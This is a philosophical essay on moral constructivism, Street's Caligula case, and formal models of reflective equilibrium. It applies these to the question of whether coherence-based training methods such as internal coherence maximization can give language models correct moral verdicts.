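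Street doesn't think we should tolerate Caligula. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, quotes a later paper in which Street says that if we ever met such people, we would have reason to "band together against them, lock them up, and throw away the key". A Humean constructivist can therefore oppose Caligula as fiercely as anyone, but can't say that he has overlooked a reason not to torture people.

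### How much does it cost to say he isn't mistaken?

Hopster thinks the possibility of an ideally coherent Caligula may be less of a problem for constructivists than critics suppose, because ordinary people aren't consistent moral realists. In one study he discusses, between 60% and 85% of responses treated the wrongness of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as objective, compared with 15% for abortion in the first three months of pregnancy. In another, people were less inclined to think that someone had to be mistaken when a moral disagreement involved a very different culture or extraterrestrials. If an ideally coherent Caligula would be more like an alien than a human being, people might not insist that he is wrong.

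But neither study tested a case like Caligula's, as Hopster acknowledges. Someone could easily be a relativist about an alien's marriage customs but not about an alien who tortures children. Such surveys also measure what people think about moral mistakes, which is only weak evidence about whether Caligula is making one.

A more realistic example is harder for the Humean constructivist. Suppose a former member of the Ku Klux Klan comes to believe that he had good reason to leave years before he did. If his old values gave him a reason to reject racism without his realizing it, the constructivist can agree with him. If they didn't, Hopster says it would be peculiar for the man to criticize his younger self for failing to find a reason he couldn't have found.

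However, the former Klansman doesn't have to think his younger self reasoned badly. He may think that the suffering of the people he terrorized was a reason to stop, whether or not any of his values at the time could have led him to see it. That seems sensible, but Humean constructivists have to say it is false. They can do so without contradicting themselves, but it is a serious drawback of rejecting step 3.

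### People with too few reasons

Caligula seems to have a reason that nobody should have. Constructivism can also leave someone without a reason he should have. *Practical Reason Not as Such* (Walden, 2018) describes someone who is completely indifferent to a person on fire. If nothing else he values requires him to help, a Humean constructivist has to say that he has no reason to put out the flames.

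People with incoherent values may lose even more of their reasons. In an example from *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, you go to a café for lunch and judge both that you ought to choose the soup over the salad and that you ought to choose the salad over the soup. You hold both judgments at once, which is different from being undecided. In Street's view, judgments that clash this directly aren't genuine judgments, so they can't give you reasons. You seem to have no reason to choose either dish, even though both are cheap, filling and pleasant.

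Street resolves some conflicts by giving priority to the judgment you hold more deeply. If you want a bowl of chili that contains nuts, but you are allergic to them, your wish to live a long and healthy life takes priority. This resembles weighted repair, which keeps the verdicts a model is most confident in. But it doesn't resolve the café case, where you hold both judgments weakly and about equally.

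You also judge that you ought to have lunch, and you could get lunch by ordering the soup. Perhaps that gives you a reason to order it. But the soup isn't necessary for having lunch, since the salad would do. To get the right result, the constructivist needs a principle such as "if you ought to achieve something, you have some reason to do anything that would achieve it". Killing yourself would also end your hunger, however, so this principle gives you a reason to do that. A constructivist could say the reason is extremely weak, but it would still exist despite your firm judgment that there is no such reason. That is awkward for a theory that bases your reasons on your judgments.

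Such confusion about what to order is rare, but the example matters because the fact that the soup is nourishing seems to be a reason to order it even if you are confused. So coherence may be neither necessary for having reasons nor sufficient for judging them correctly.

### Can stricter rules exclude him?

So far, "coherent" has meant little more than free of contradictions and informed about the facts. Someone might hope to exclude Caligula with a stricter definition.

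**Sensitivity to facts.** Many monstrous outlooks depend on false beliefs, and a requirement that beliefs be accurate counts against those outlooks. A slaveholder may think that the people he enslaves feel little pain, or are better off without freedom. If he gives up these false beliefs, he may have to choose between slavery and other things he values. But Caligula's outlook does not depend on such mistakes, and he would enjoy his victims' pain more if he imagined it more vividly.

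**Universalizability.** R. M. Hare used the example of the debtor to test whether a man would accept his own principle when it was applied to him. In his 1963 book *Freedom and Reason*, Hare applied the same test to a Nazi who thinks that all Jews should die. Suppose the Nazi discovers that he is of Jewish descent. Most people would then abandon the principle or look for an excuse to exempt themselves, but Hare's fanatic says that he and his family should die too. He passes the test because he applies his principle to everyone alike. A Caligula who agreed that a stronger sadist would be entitled to torture him would also pass.

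Hare admitted that he couldn't refute a fanatic this way, but he thought that real fanatics were rare. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he tried to go further by arguing that you can't fully understand someone else's suffering unless you come to want, just as strongly as they do, not to suffer it if you were in their place. The fanatic must then weigh all these wishes against his own. If his wish for the killing has a strength of 100, and two victims each wish to live with a strength of 60, he has to let them live.

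That argument relies on more than consistency. Caligula can strongly want not to be in his victim's place and still have no wish to help the actual victim. The rule that he must add up everyone's wishes and follow the total is close to utilitarianism, which many people reject. The rule would also justify the killing if the fanatic's wish had a strength of 200.

Universalizability also leaves more ordinary disagreements unsettled. Maclure points out that people on opposite sides of the abortion debate can often both claim that their reasons are universalizable.

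**Unity.** Another proposal is that a rational person's values should form a system in which general principles explain particular judgments. According to Walden, Julia Markovits asks for "systematic unity", which is more than logical consistency. Smith has a similar view of how rational reflection changes desires. This requirement does count against Parfit's man, because "pain is bad" is a simpler principle than "pain is bad except on Tuesdays" and he can't explain the exception.

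But Caligula's outlook can be very well unified. Write *wᵢ* for the well-being of each person other than himself. An altruist who wants other people to do as well as possible, and a Caligula who wants them to do as badly as possible, rank outcomes by

$$V_{\text{altruist}} = \sum_i w_i, \qquad V_{\text{Caligula}} = -\sum_i w_i$$

The two formulas differ by a minus sign, and each explains its holder's judgments equally neatly. An ordinary decent person, who cares about promises, fairness, desert and her own children, has a much less unified outlook than either holder. If unity were what mattered, Caligula's outlook would be better than hers.

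Caligula might think other people's pain is good but his own is bad, simply because it is his. Most people also give extra weight to their own pain and their children's, though Caligula's reason may seem arbitrary. A rule that forbids his distinction but allows a parent's needs a list of the differences that matter morally, and anyone who writes that list is taking a moral position. A fanatical Caligula who welcomed his own torture wouldn't need the distinction.

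**Social norms.** Walden agrees that consistency leaves many questions about reasons open, and thinks that the norms people have absorbed from their society help to answer them. In his example, a man called Igor lives in an honor culture, and somebody insults him. Igor wants to keep his honor, which he could do without a duel by playing an elaborate practical joke or making a stirring speech. He has a reason to issue a challenge only because his upbringing keeps him from seriously considering these alternatives. If Caligula had absorbed decent norms in the same way, he might have reasons not to torture people. But this approach depends on the society having good norms, since the norms of Igor's society give him a reason to risk killing a man over an insult.

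### What a consistency check can't see

Bertrand Russell raised the underlying problem more than a century ago, in an objection to the theory that truth *is* coherence. As Hussain retells it in *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism* (2012), a novelist could start with the false statement that Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder and add other false statements until the whole story was as coherent as the truth.

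Defenders of the coherence theory usually reply that a statement has to cohere with what people actually believe, which rules out the story about the bishop because nobody believes it. Street's constructivism similarly starts from the values a person actually has, but this doesn't rule out Caligula's values, because he does hold them.

Some constructivists may not be able to use this reply. Hussain considers a theory on which every fact about practical reasons, including facts about how people ought to reason, consists in what a suitable procedure would produce. On this theory, the fact that Bishop Stubbs was irrational would consist only in the fact that the procedure would produce that verdict. This second fact would consist only in the fact that the procedure would produce the verdict that the second fact holds, and so on forever. A matching series starts from the claim that he was *not*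 irrational, and nothing within either series determines which one is right. Hussain doesn't claim that this is fatal, but such a constructivist still has to explain what would determine whether Stubbs was irrational.

A training signal made only of consistency checks faces the same difficulty. Reversing every comparison in a consistent ranking leaves it consistent, as with the patterns of yes-or-no answers earlier, because the reversal creates no cycles and cases that received matching verdicts still match. So a program that checks only for transitivity, negation and the equal treatment of like cases must give a kind person's ranking and its exact reverse the same score. To score the kind ranking higher, the program needs some information about the outcomes themselves, for example that agony is worse than a headache. This matters even for models nothing like Caligula, since GPT-4o's unequal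 valuations of lives from different countries could be free of cycles too.

We can infer almost nothing about how likely such an outlook is from the fact that Caligula is possible. Maclure considers him conceivable but highly improbable, because people form their values within a society that already has moral norms. He thinks only something like mental illness or a personality disorder would produce such a person. Hopster doubts that even the historical Caligula qualified, who seems to have killed on a whim and left no sign of being reflective or well informed. Humans' shared evolutionary history also makes a taste for unlimited cruelty unusual.

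People mostly condemn torture in the writing that language models learn from, so a search for coherent verdicts that starts from a pretrained model probably won't settle on Caligula's outlook.

As with slavery, that protection is much weaker when a monstrous view is common. Maclure admits that his own form of constructivism would offer no way to criticize a society made up entirely of coherent Caligulas. A model trained only on that society's writing could pass every consistency check and still recommend torture.

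## Do different moral starting points converge on one equilibrium?

Different moral starting points probably don't converge on one equilibrium. In computer simulations of reflective equilibrium, agents with different starting commitments usually end up somewhat closer together, but most don't reach the same view. Even agents with identical starting commitments can reach different views because they resolve conflicts differently. These simulated agents reason about abstract sentences, so the implications for ethics are less certain, and those for language models even less so.

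### Goodman, Rawls and Daniels

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the procedure in 1955, in a discussion of logic. People justify their rules of inference and the particular inferences they accept by showing that they fit each other. They change a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they aren't willing to change. John Rawls applied the idea to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium.

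The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that, for Rawls, people should start from considered judgments, which they make in circumstances suited to moral deliberation. A judgment you make about your brother during a shouting match doesn't qualify. Considered judgments can be about particular cases or as general as "people should keep their promises".

Norman Daniels later developed a distinction between narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. If you think parents may spank their children, and you find a principle about parental authority that fits this and your other judgments about families, you are in narrow equilibrium. To reach wide equilibrium, you would also have to consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories, including what psychologists have learned about how spanking affects children. Most defenders of the method prefer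 the wide form because the narrow one can leave a prejudice unchanged.

Critics have complained since the 1970s that reflective equilibrium leads different people to different conclusions. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, separates two versions of the complaint. Peter Singer and others think the method is too conservative, so differences in people's starting judgments persist. Others think the order in which someone makes revisions, or a free choice between equally good ones, can determine their conclusions.

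### Three judgments about population

The mere addition paradox, which Derek Parfit published in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), shows how careful people can reach different conclusions. It compares three populations. In the version below, the numbers represent how well each person's life goes, and a life above zero is worth living.

| Population | Number of people | Well-being of each person |
|---|---|---|
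| A | 1 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million, and 1 million others | 100 for the first group, 40 for the others |
| B | 2 million | 80 |

The two groups in A+ live on separate continents and don't know about each other, so neither is exploiting the other. Many people find all of these judgments plausible:

1. A+ is not worse than A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living, and nobody loses anything.
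2. B is better than A+, because well-being is equal and the average is higher (80 instead of 70).
3. B is worse than A, because a smaller population with excellent lives is better than a larger one with less good lives.

If "better than" is transitive, the three judgments can't all be true. By the third judgment, A is better than B, and by the second, B is better than A+. So A is better than A+, which contradicts the first.

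Each way of resolving the inconsistency has serious defenders. Someone who ranks populations by total well-being will reject the third judgment, since B's total is 160 million and A's is 100 million. But the same reasoning favors B's successor over B, and so on. If each round doubles the population and cuts well-being by a fifth, after twenty rounds there are about a trillion people with a well-being of 1.15 each, and ranking by total well-being puts this population above A. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, and some philosophers, including Michael Huemer, accept it.

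Someone who ranks populations by average well-being will reject the first judgment instead, but must then accept that creating a person with a happy life can make things worse merely because everyone else is happier. Parfit later suggested that a change can be for the worse if it destroys the best things in life, even when it benefits people overall. That would be a reason to reject the second judgment at some point in the series. Larry Temkin gives up transitivity, as he does in the case of the agony and the itch.

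Now suppose Ana and Ben are both 90% confident in the second judgment. Ana is 80% confident in the first and 70% in the third, while Ben is 70% confident in the first and 80% in the third. Weighted repair, which in a case like this drops the judgment held with the least confidence, makes Ana give up the third and Ben give up the first. Although they began only ten percentage points apart on two judgments, Ana now thinks it can be good to have more people with somewhat worse lives, and Ben thinks it can be bad to add happy people even when nobody else is affected.

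### Giving an equilibrium a score

To find out whether such differences usually survive reflection, somebody has to describe reflection precisely enough for a computer to carry it out. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, did this with agents who have commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. A fixed list of arguments specifies which sentences follow from which. The agent tries to maximize

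$$Z = \alpha_A\, A(C, T) + \alpha_S\, S(T) + \alpha_F\, F(C \mid C_0)$$

where *C* is the agent's current commitments, *C₀* its initial ones and *T* its theory. The three weights add up to 1. Each of the other terms is 1 minus the square of some shortfall, so small failures cost little:

- **Account (*A*)** falls when the commitments and the theory's implications come apart. The penalty is smaller if the theory merely implies something on which the agent has no view.
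- **Systematicity (*S*)** is higher for a theory with few principles and many implications.
- **Faithfulness (*F*)** falls when the agent drops or reverses an initial commitment.

The agent first picks the theory that scores best with its commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats until nothing changes. The score never falls, and the process always ends.

In Freivogel's example about killing one person to save five, the agent initially believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and that a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. A fourth claim, that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone, implies the first and third judgments but contradicts the second.

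The table compares two ways of settling this. The first set of weights is Freivogel's, and the second gives much more importance to faithfulness.

| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Score with weights 0.45, 0.05, 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the general principle and condemn diverting the trolley | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Reject it and keep the three judgments as separate principles | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.988 |

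Two agents with the same judgments and arguments can disagree about diverting the trolley just because one gives more weight to having a simple theory. Beisbart and colleagues don't claim to know the right weights. They suggest that the method might require particular weights, that the weights might depend on the topic, or that each person might be free to choose them.

Agents can diverge even with the same weights. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has five commitments, and two rival principles each imply three of them and contradict one. The two principles are equally good given the agent's original commitments, so the program picks one at random. It then gradually discards whatever doesn't fit, and ends with a tidy theory that is built on one principle and rejects the other.

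### Closer, but seldom the same

Freivogel used this model to test how often agents converge. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each built from seven sentences and their negations, and gave two agents random initial commitments for each set. He focused on the best equilibria, in which no other state scores higher and the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. The process reached at least one of these from about half of the 26,000 starting points.

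Of the starting points that led to such an equilibrium, 77% led to only one. But when both agents in a pair had a single possible endpoint, they shared it in only 27% of pairs (648 of 2,444).

Freivogel also measured weaker kinds of agreement, such as compatibility. Two agents' commitments are compatible if they could all be true together. The table shows how the results varied with the weights.

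| Weights for account, systematicity, faithfulness | Both agents reach the same endpoint | Compatible at the start | Compatible at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |

Some of the rise in compatibility comes from agents removing their own contradictions rather than moving toward each other. An agent whose own commitments are inconsistent can't be compatible with anyone, and many of the random starting points were inconsistent. A better measure of convergence is similarity, which is 1 for identical commitments and 0 for agents who contradict each other on every sentence. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57 with the weights in the middle row, but only from 0.54 to 0.55 with those in the bottom row.

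Freivogel thinks that systematicity produces most of the convergence, because few theories are both simple and wide-ranging, and agents who want one have few to choose from. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for treating agreement as a sign of truth. Agents who agree because they all prefer simple theories will agree on something simple whether or not the truth is simple. If W. D. Ross was right that there are several basic duties with no fixed order of importance, a strong preference for simplicity would lead all of them to the same mistake.

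The most extreme complaint against reflective equilibrium is that it can justify anything. Freivogel tested this on 30 sets of arguments, starting an agent from each of the 2,186 possible sets of commitments that didn't contain both a sentence and its negation. For a typical set of arguments, 870 of these starting points led to one of the best equilibria, and there were only 22 different endpoints. Reflection therefore ruled out most combinations of views. Yet in all 30 cases, every sentence was accepted at one endpoint and rejected at another. If one of the sentences had been "eating meat is wrong", some agents would have ended up accepting it and others rejecting it.

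Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view, but not just any view. He adds that real people who reached opposite conclusions would notice the disagreement and could treat it as a reason to think again. His agents never meet, so they can't do this. But they all accept the same arguments and weigh simplicity and faithfulness in the same way, which people usually don't.

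Other versions of the procedure may also behave differently. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tested the original model and three variants and concluded that the choice between them depends on context.

### Starting together and drifting apart

Beisbart and colleagues' agents can see every relevant sentence from the start. People tend to come across moral problems one at a time, as do the agents in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model (*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, 2023). Each case in this model is a list of five yes-or-no features, which makes 32 possible cases. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle.

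For example, a principle might say when it is wrong to break a promise. In the central case, the promise was serious, you made it freely, you have no excuse, the other person suffers, and you profit. If the tolerance allows a case to differ from the central one in at most one feature, the principle condemns six of the 32 possible combinations of these features. You then hear about someone who had a good excuse for breaking a promise and didn't profit, but you still feel that breaking it was wrong. The principle doesn't cover this case, because the case differs from the central one in two features.

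An agent in this position can ignore the intuition, come back to the case later, raise the tolerance or choose a new central case. If you raise the tolerance to two features, the principle condemns 16 cases. If you change the central case to one in which you don't profit, it still condemns six, but only two of them are the same as before. All four options are reasonable ways to reflect, and the choice affects which later cases will cause trouble.

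Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with communities of ten agents. When the agents began with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Agents that began with the same principle ended up closer together, but they still tended to drift apart, and they drifted more when they had more intuitions. Although intuitions are supposed to guide reflection, each one that conflicts with a principle forces a choice, and two agents can choose differently.

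Agents tended to converge only when they shared nearly everything: the starting principle, the order of the cases, the number of intuitions, the usual way of resolving conflicts, and a ranking of which features matter most. Even then they sometimes diverged. It helped to make the intuitions follow a pattern, so that every case an agent was inclined to accept had a particular feature, but only when intuitions were rare.

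The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that people may fail to converge because they start from different places. Baumgaertner and Lassiter agree that this happens, but their results show that people can also fail to converge when they start from the same place.

Two features of the model make agreement look harder than it probably is. First, agents can never reverse a verdict once they have accepted or rejected a case. This guarantees that each agent reaches an equilibrium, but it makes early choices permanent, whereas people can and do change their verdicts. Second, the main results count two principles as different even if they disagree about only a few cases. This matters less, because when the researchers checked how close the agents' principles were, most differed on more than a few cases.

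Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who talked to each other would agree more often. They mention courts, where judges try to follow earlier decisions on the same subject. This produces agreement, but a bad early decision can spread to everyone.

### Would people agree if they knew more?

The best argument for convergence is that people who disagree about ethics often disagree about other things too. Suppose one parent supports spanking because she thinks it makes children behave better, and another opposes it because he thinks it makes them behave worse. Good evidence could settle their dispute. They may also have heard different arguments, and wide reflective equilibrium requires them to consider the same ones. As people accommodate more of the same facts and arguments, fewer overall views remain possible.

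In science, shared evidence can overcome very different starting points. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. You are 90% sure that it favors heads, and I am only 10% sure. After we see ten more heads than tails, you should be 99.998% sure and I should be 99.8% sure. Our original disagreement hardly matters, because we saw the same tosses and agree on how to interpret them.

Ethics has no obvious equivalent of the coin. Reflective equilibrium tests principles mainly by how well they fit judgments about cases, and people's judgments differ. If a third parent thinks that hitting a child is wrong even when it improves behavior, more evidence about behavior won't make her and the first parent agree. They could still converge if one of them has other commitments that conflict with her view. But as with Ana and Ben, the conflict alone doesn't determine which commitment to give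 up.

Tersman (2024), in *Seeking a reflective equilibrium in the face of disagreement*, argues that to assess the method we need to know how its users should respond when they learn that others disagree. This seems right. If you reach an equilibrium and then meet someone equally careful who reached a different one, you have learned something relevant to whether yours is correct. You might look for a fact that one of you missed, or become less confident. If the method lets you ignore the other person, it looks like a way of becoming comfortable with whatever you already thought.

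What we can conclude from the disagreement depends on what makes moral judgments correct. If there are moral facts that hold for everyone, at least one of two conflicting equilibria is mistaken, so reaching equilibrium can't guarantee truth, though it could still improve most people's views. On Sharon Street's constructivism, two people with different values can both be right about what they themselves have reason to do, so their divergence isn't a fault in the method. Such divergence would be ordinary, and Caligula and his victims would be an extreme case of it.

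### Would two models reach the same verdicts?

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) begins with a few random labels and uses a particular pretrained model's probabilities, and a developer can run it in any language the model knows. Changing any of these starting points could change the resulting moral verdicts.

ICM's random start probably matters when the search could settle on more than one set of labels. The search stops changing labels once each is the likelier one given the others and no two contradict each other. A set of cautious verdicts on dilemmas could meet both conditions, and so could a set of bold ones. Suppose a model has no preference between the two and expects each verdict to match the majority so far. Eight random starting labels will have a cautious majority 36% of the time, a bold majority 36% of the time, and a tie otherwise, so the first few labels could decide thousands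 of later ones.

Real models usually do have a preference, which can lead the search to the same verdicts from most starting points. ICM, for example, mostly recovered when Wen and colleagues deliberately gave it wrong starting labels. But those tests used questions with accepted answers, where a pretrained model is likely to strongly favor one answer. Contrast-consistent search was less stable in the banana-and-shed experiment, where the feature it found depended on the random start.

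Published accuracy figures also put limits on how much different base models can disagree. If two models match the same yes-or-no answer key on shares *a* and *b* of the questions, the share on which they match each other is between

$$a + b - 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - |a - b|$$

On the commonsense part of ETHICS, ICM scored 86% with Llama 8B and 96% with Mistral. If both models labeled the same claims, they must have agreed with each other on 82% to 90% of them. On the utilitarian part, where each scored 60%, they could have agreed on anywhere from 20% to 100%. So the two models largely converge on questions that people find easy, but these scores are almost no evidence of whether they converge on harder ones.

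A direct experiment wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could collect a few hundred easy cases and a few hundred disputed ones, including some from population ethics, and write new versions that no model has trained on. They could then run ICM with twenty random starts on each of several base models, and repeat this with careful translations into several languages. As in Freivogel's simulations, they should measure agreement before and after the search, because models that agreed from the beginning haven't converged.

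They would also have to correct for agreement by chance. If two models each call 90% of acts permissible, they will agree 82% of the time even if their verdicts are unrelated. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

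The average could still obscure the most interesting result, which is that the runs settle into two stable outlooks. Suppose half the runs end with cautious verdicts and half with bold ones, that runs of the same type agree on 90% of cases, and that runs of opposite types agree on 10%. Two runs picked at random will agree 50% of the time on average, just as if the labels were coin tosses. To detect the two outlooks, the researchers would need to look at how the runs cluster.

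If the runs disagreed, we would know that coherence and pretraining together don't settle the disputed questions. If they all agreed, that wouldn't show they had found the right answers, because companies train their models on much of the same text, which could itself explain the agreement.

Suppose five models are each right about 70% of the time on yes-or-no moral questions. If their errors were independent and all five gave the same answer, that answer would be right about 99% of the time. Now suppose that on 80% of questions, all five repeat the verdict most common in their training text, which is right 70% of the time, and judge independently on the rest. A unanimous answer is then right only 71% of the time, hardly better than a single model's answer. Most of the unanimous answers come from the shared text, so adding a sixth model trained on it would make almost no difference.

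Agreement between models would be stronger evidence if they had learned from different sources. Researchers could compare a model trained only on writing from before 1900 with one trained only on recent writing, or compare models trained separately on Chinese, Arabic and English texts. Asking one multilingual model the same question in all three languages is a weaker test, because what it learned from English may also shape its answers in the other two. Even separately trained models could share a mistake that most human societies have made, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

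## What could tie a coherent outlook to correct verdicts?

Making judgments coherent can lead to correct verdicts if enough of the judgments were already likely to be right. A judgment's initial credibility is the chance that it is right before anyone considers how well it fits with others. Philosophers disagree about whether moral judgments have any. Whatever credibility a language model's verdicts have comes mostly from the people who wrote its training text. A developer can add more by supplying verdicts, principles or facts, but this usually takes some human moral judgment.

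### Credible or merely believed

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected to reflective equilibrium in 1979, arguing that making judgments fit together gives you no reason to trust them unless some were credible at the start, and that believing something doesn't make it credible. Observations can meet this standard. If three people read a thermometer and agree, we know enough about eyes and thermometers to see why their agreement is evidence. Brandt saw no comparable grounds for trusting moral judgments. Cloos (2009), in *The Evidential Weight of Considered Moral Judgments*, calls this the input objection.

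Defenders of reflective equilibrium often reply that every inquiry has to begin from what seems true. You can't check your eyesight without using your eyes or another sense, which you would then have to check too. *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium* responds to Brandt by conceding that the method doesn't guarantee truth, but defends it as the only rational one.

This is a reasonable defense of a person thinking about ethics, since she has no judgments to start from except her own. It works less well for a developer. A developer doesn't have to start from a pretrained model's verdicts, so one who does needs some reason to think they are good.

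In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath describe someone who judges, calmly and confidently, that people are sometimes required to kill at random. He could carry out the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and end up with a coherent theory that requires random killing. To prevent this, you could require the starting judgments to be reasonable. But then the main task would be to explain what makes a judgment reasonable, and the method doesn't explain that.

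Rawls's filter is too weak to exclude the random killer. According to *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, it removes judgments that rest on bad information, faulty deductions or personal interest, and often leaves many that contradict one another. Baumberger and Brun add the stronger requirement that enough of the resulting commitments have some credibility independent of their coherence. Others would filter less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Lewis's view that intuitions are simply opinions, which philosophers should try to bring into equilibrium. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* also argues against selecting considered judgments in advance. The process may well remove a person's bad opinions if most of their opinions are sound, but Brandt wanted someone to defend the assumption that most of them are.

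Internal coherence maximization (ICM) is closer to Lewis's approach. A pretrained model has learned from both careful essays and angry arguments, and ICM doesn't distinguish between them. A developer could add a crude filter without labels by discarding verdicts that change when the model reads the same case several times. This would remove some verdicts that resemble hasty human judgments, but it would keep verdicts endorsing random killing if the model gave them every time.

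### Did evolution care about moral truth?

Sharon Street thinks moral realists face a particularly serious version of the input problem. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) begins with the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Across cultures, people tend to think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favors. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help others who have groomed them or shared food with them.

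Street thinks evolution shaped our moral judgments indirectly, through more basic inclinations that culture and reflection then modified. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that circumstances sometimes called for killing another man's offspring, and our considered moral judgments would probably be different too.

A realist has to say how evolution's influence on our value judgments is related to moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If there is no relation, evolution has pushed our judgments around as wind and tides push a boat bound for Bermuda, and we would need extraordinary luck for them to be correct. Reflection may not correct them because, as Street points out, it tests some value judgments against others. If most of them are wrong, she says, we are "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

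The realist could instead say that evolution favored ancestors who recognized moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. Judging that you should return favors helped our ancestors by getting them to return favors, and it would have done so whether or not the judgment was true. A reflex that pulls your hand away from a hot surface is useful in much the same way. This explanation is simpler and clearer because it doesn't mention moral truths, and it better explains why people make these judgments and not others.

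Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agrees that realists need to explain why our moral beliefs match the moral truths. His answer is a "pre-established harmony", in which neither the beliefs nor the truths produce the other. In outline:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Natural selection led us to value things that promote survival.
3. So many of the things we value really are at least somewhat good.

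In one version of what philosophers call a third-factor explanation, survival is the factor that links our moral beliefs to the moral truths. On this account, evolution could give us roughly accurate moral beliefs without our ancestors ever detecting a moral truth.

The obvious objection is that evolution would have made us believe survival is good whether or not it is. Intelligent lions could argue that killing a rival's cubs is good, that selection led them to value it, and that their values are therefore accurate. A realist can reply that the lions' starting belief is false and ours is true, and that nobody can explain why *any* human faculty is reliable without using beliefs that the faculty helped to produce. That seems right, and it means that someone who already thinks survival is good needn't treat the match between our values and the moral truth as a miracle. But the explanation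 doesn't help anyone who doesn't know whether to start from the lions' values or ours.

Even if the evolutionary argument succeeds, it supports some judgments more than others. Groups survive better when their members keep promises and don't kill one another, so we might expect evolution to have made us fairly reliable judges of how to treat our neighbors. We have much less reason to expect that we are reliable judges of how to treat foreigners, pigs or people who will live in a thousand years.

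### What a model inherits

Street notes that a dilemma like her Darwinian one arises for any influence on our values that is extensive enough and that scientists can explain without mentioning moral truths. Pretraining is such an influence on a language model. Developers trained the model to predict text, so we can explain why it calls lying wrong by pointing out that people often write that lying is wrong. The explanation would be the same if those people were mistaken.

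Enoch's explanation doesn't apply to the model directly either, because predicting text well has no obvious connection with anything good. It could apply only to the people who wrote the text. Suppose the usual human verdict is right on a share *h* of yes-or-no moral questions, and the model reproduces that verdict on a share *g* of them. If the model is equally likely to depart from right and wrong human verdicts, its chance of being right is

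$$hg + (1-h)(1-g)$$

| Human verdicts that are right | Model matches them 90% of the time | Model always matches them |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 30% |

The results on everyday morality are evidence about *g*. By raising Mistral's agreement with human labels, ICM made the model's verdicts a much better indication of what the annotators thought. This is progress toward moral truth on questions where the annotators were mostly right, but if they were mostly wrong, closer agreement would have made the model's verdicts less accurate.

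A method could also beat *h* by using arguments in the training text that most people ignore, as in the example of the vegetarian writers. But those arguments need credible premises too, and the premises come from the same text.

### Whether coherence is evidence or something more

So far the question has been whether coherent verdicts match moral facts. That is the right question if moral realism is true, and the answer depends on the input. Under realism, coherence can be evidence that a verdict is true, but it can't make the verdict true.

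Constructivism gives coherence a bigger role. On the version Street sketches, a judgment about your own reasons is correct if you would still hold it in reflective equilibrium. Coherence is then part of what makes the judgment correct, so there is little need for a separate argument that coherence leads to the truth. Evolution doesn't threaten this view, since it only helps explain where people's starting values came from.

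But the verdict is correct only for someone with that starting point, and it isn't clear whose starting point a pretrained model has. Its verdicts come from the pooled writing of millions of people, and as with the three authors who wrote about fishing, the pooled view may belong to nobody. A constructivist who wanted a model to give you correct advice should therefore have it start from *your* judgments and help you make them coherent, because running ICM on the model's own verdicts would bring the wrong values into equilibrium.

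Expressivists treat consistency as one standard for attitudes, but they can also admire attitudes for being well informed, impartial and sympathetic, and condemn Caligula's attitudes however well they fit together. (Some, including Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, also defend saying that torture would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Street sets their view aside.) For an expressivist, asking whether a model's coherent outlook is correct is asking a moral question. Answering it requires a moral judgment of one's own, which a consistency score can't replace.

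All three views therefore give a developer a reason to supplement the model's own verdicts. The additions below can be called anchors because they limit which coherent outlooks a method can settle on.

### Keeping a few verdicts fixed

The simplest anchor is a verdict that the program isn't allowed to change, and even one can help a lot. In the charity example, weighted repair broke the cycle by dropping "wells above vaccinations". If the true ranking was wells, vaccinations, school meals, this left the model with two mistakes.

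Now suppose the developer knows that wells are better than vaccinations and fixes that comparison. The program then has to drop one of the other comparisons to break the cycle. Dropping "school meals above wells" scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and dropping "vaccinations above school meals" scores 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The program chooses the higher-scoring option, which gives the true ranking, so one correct label removes both mistakes.

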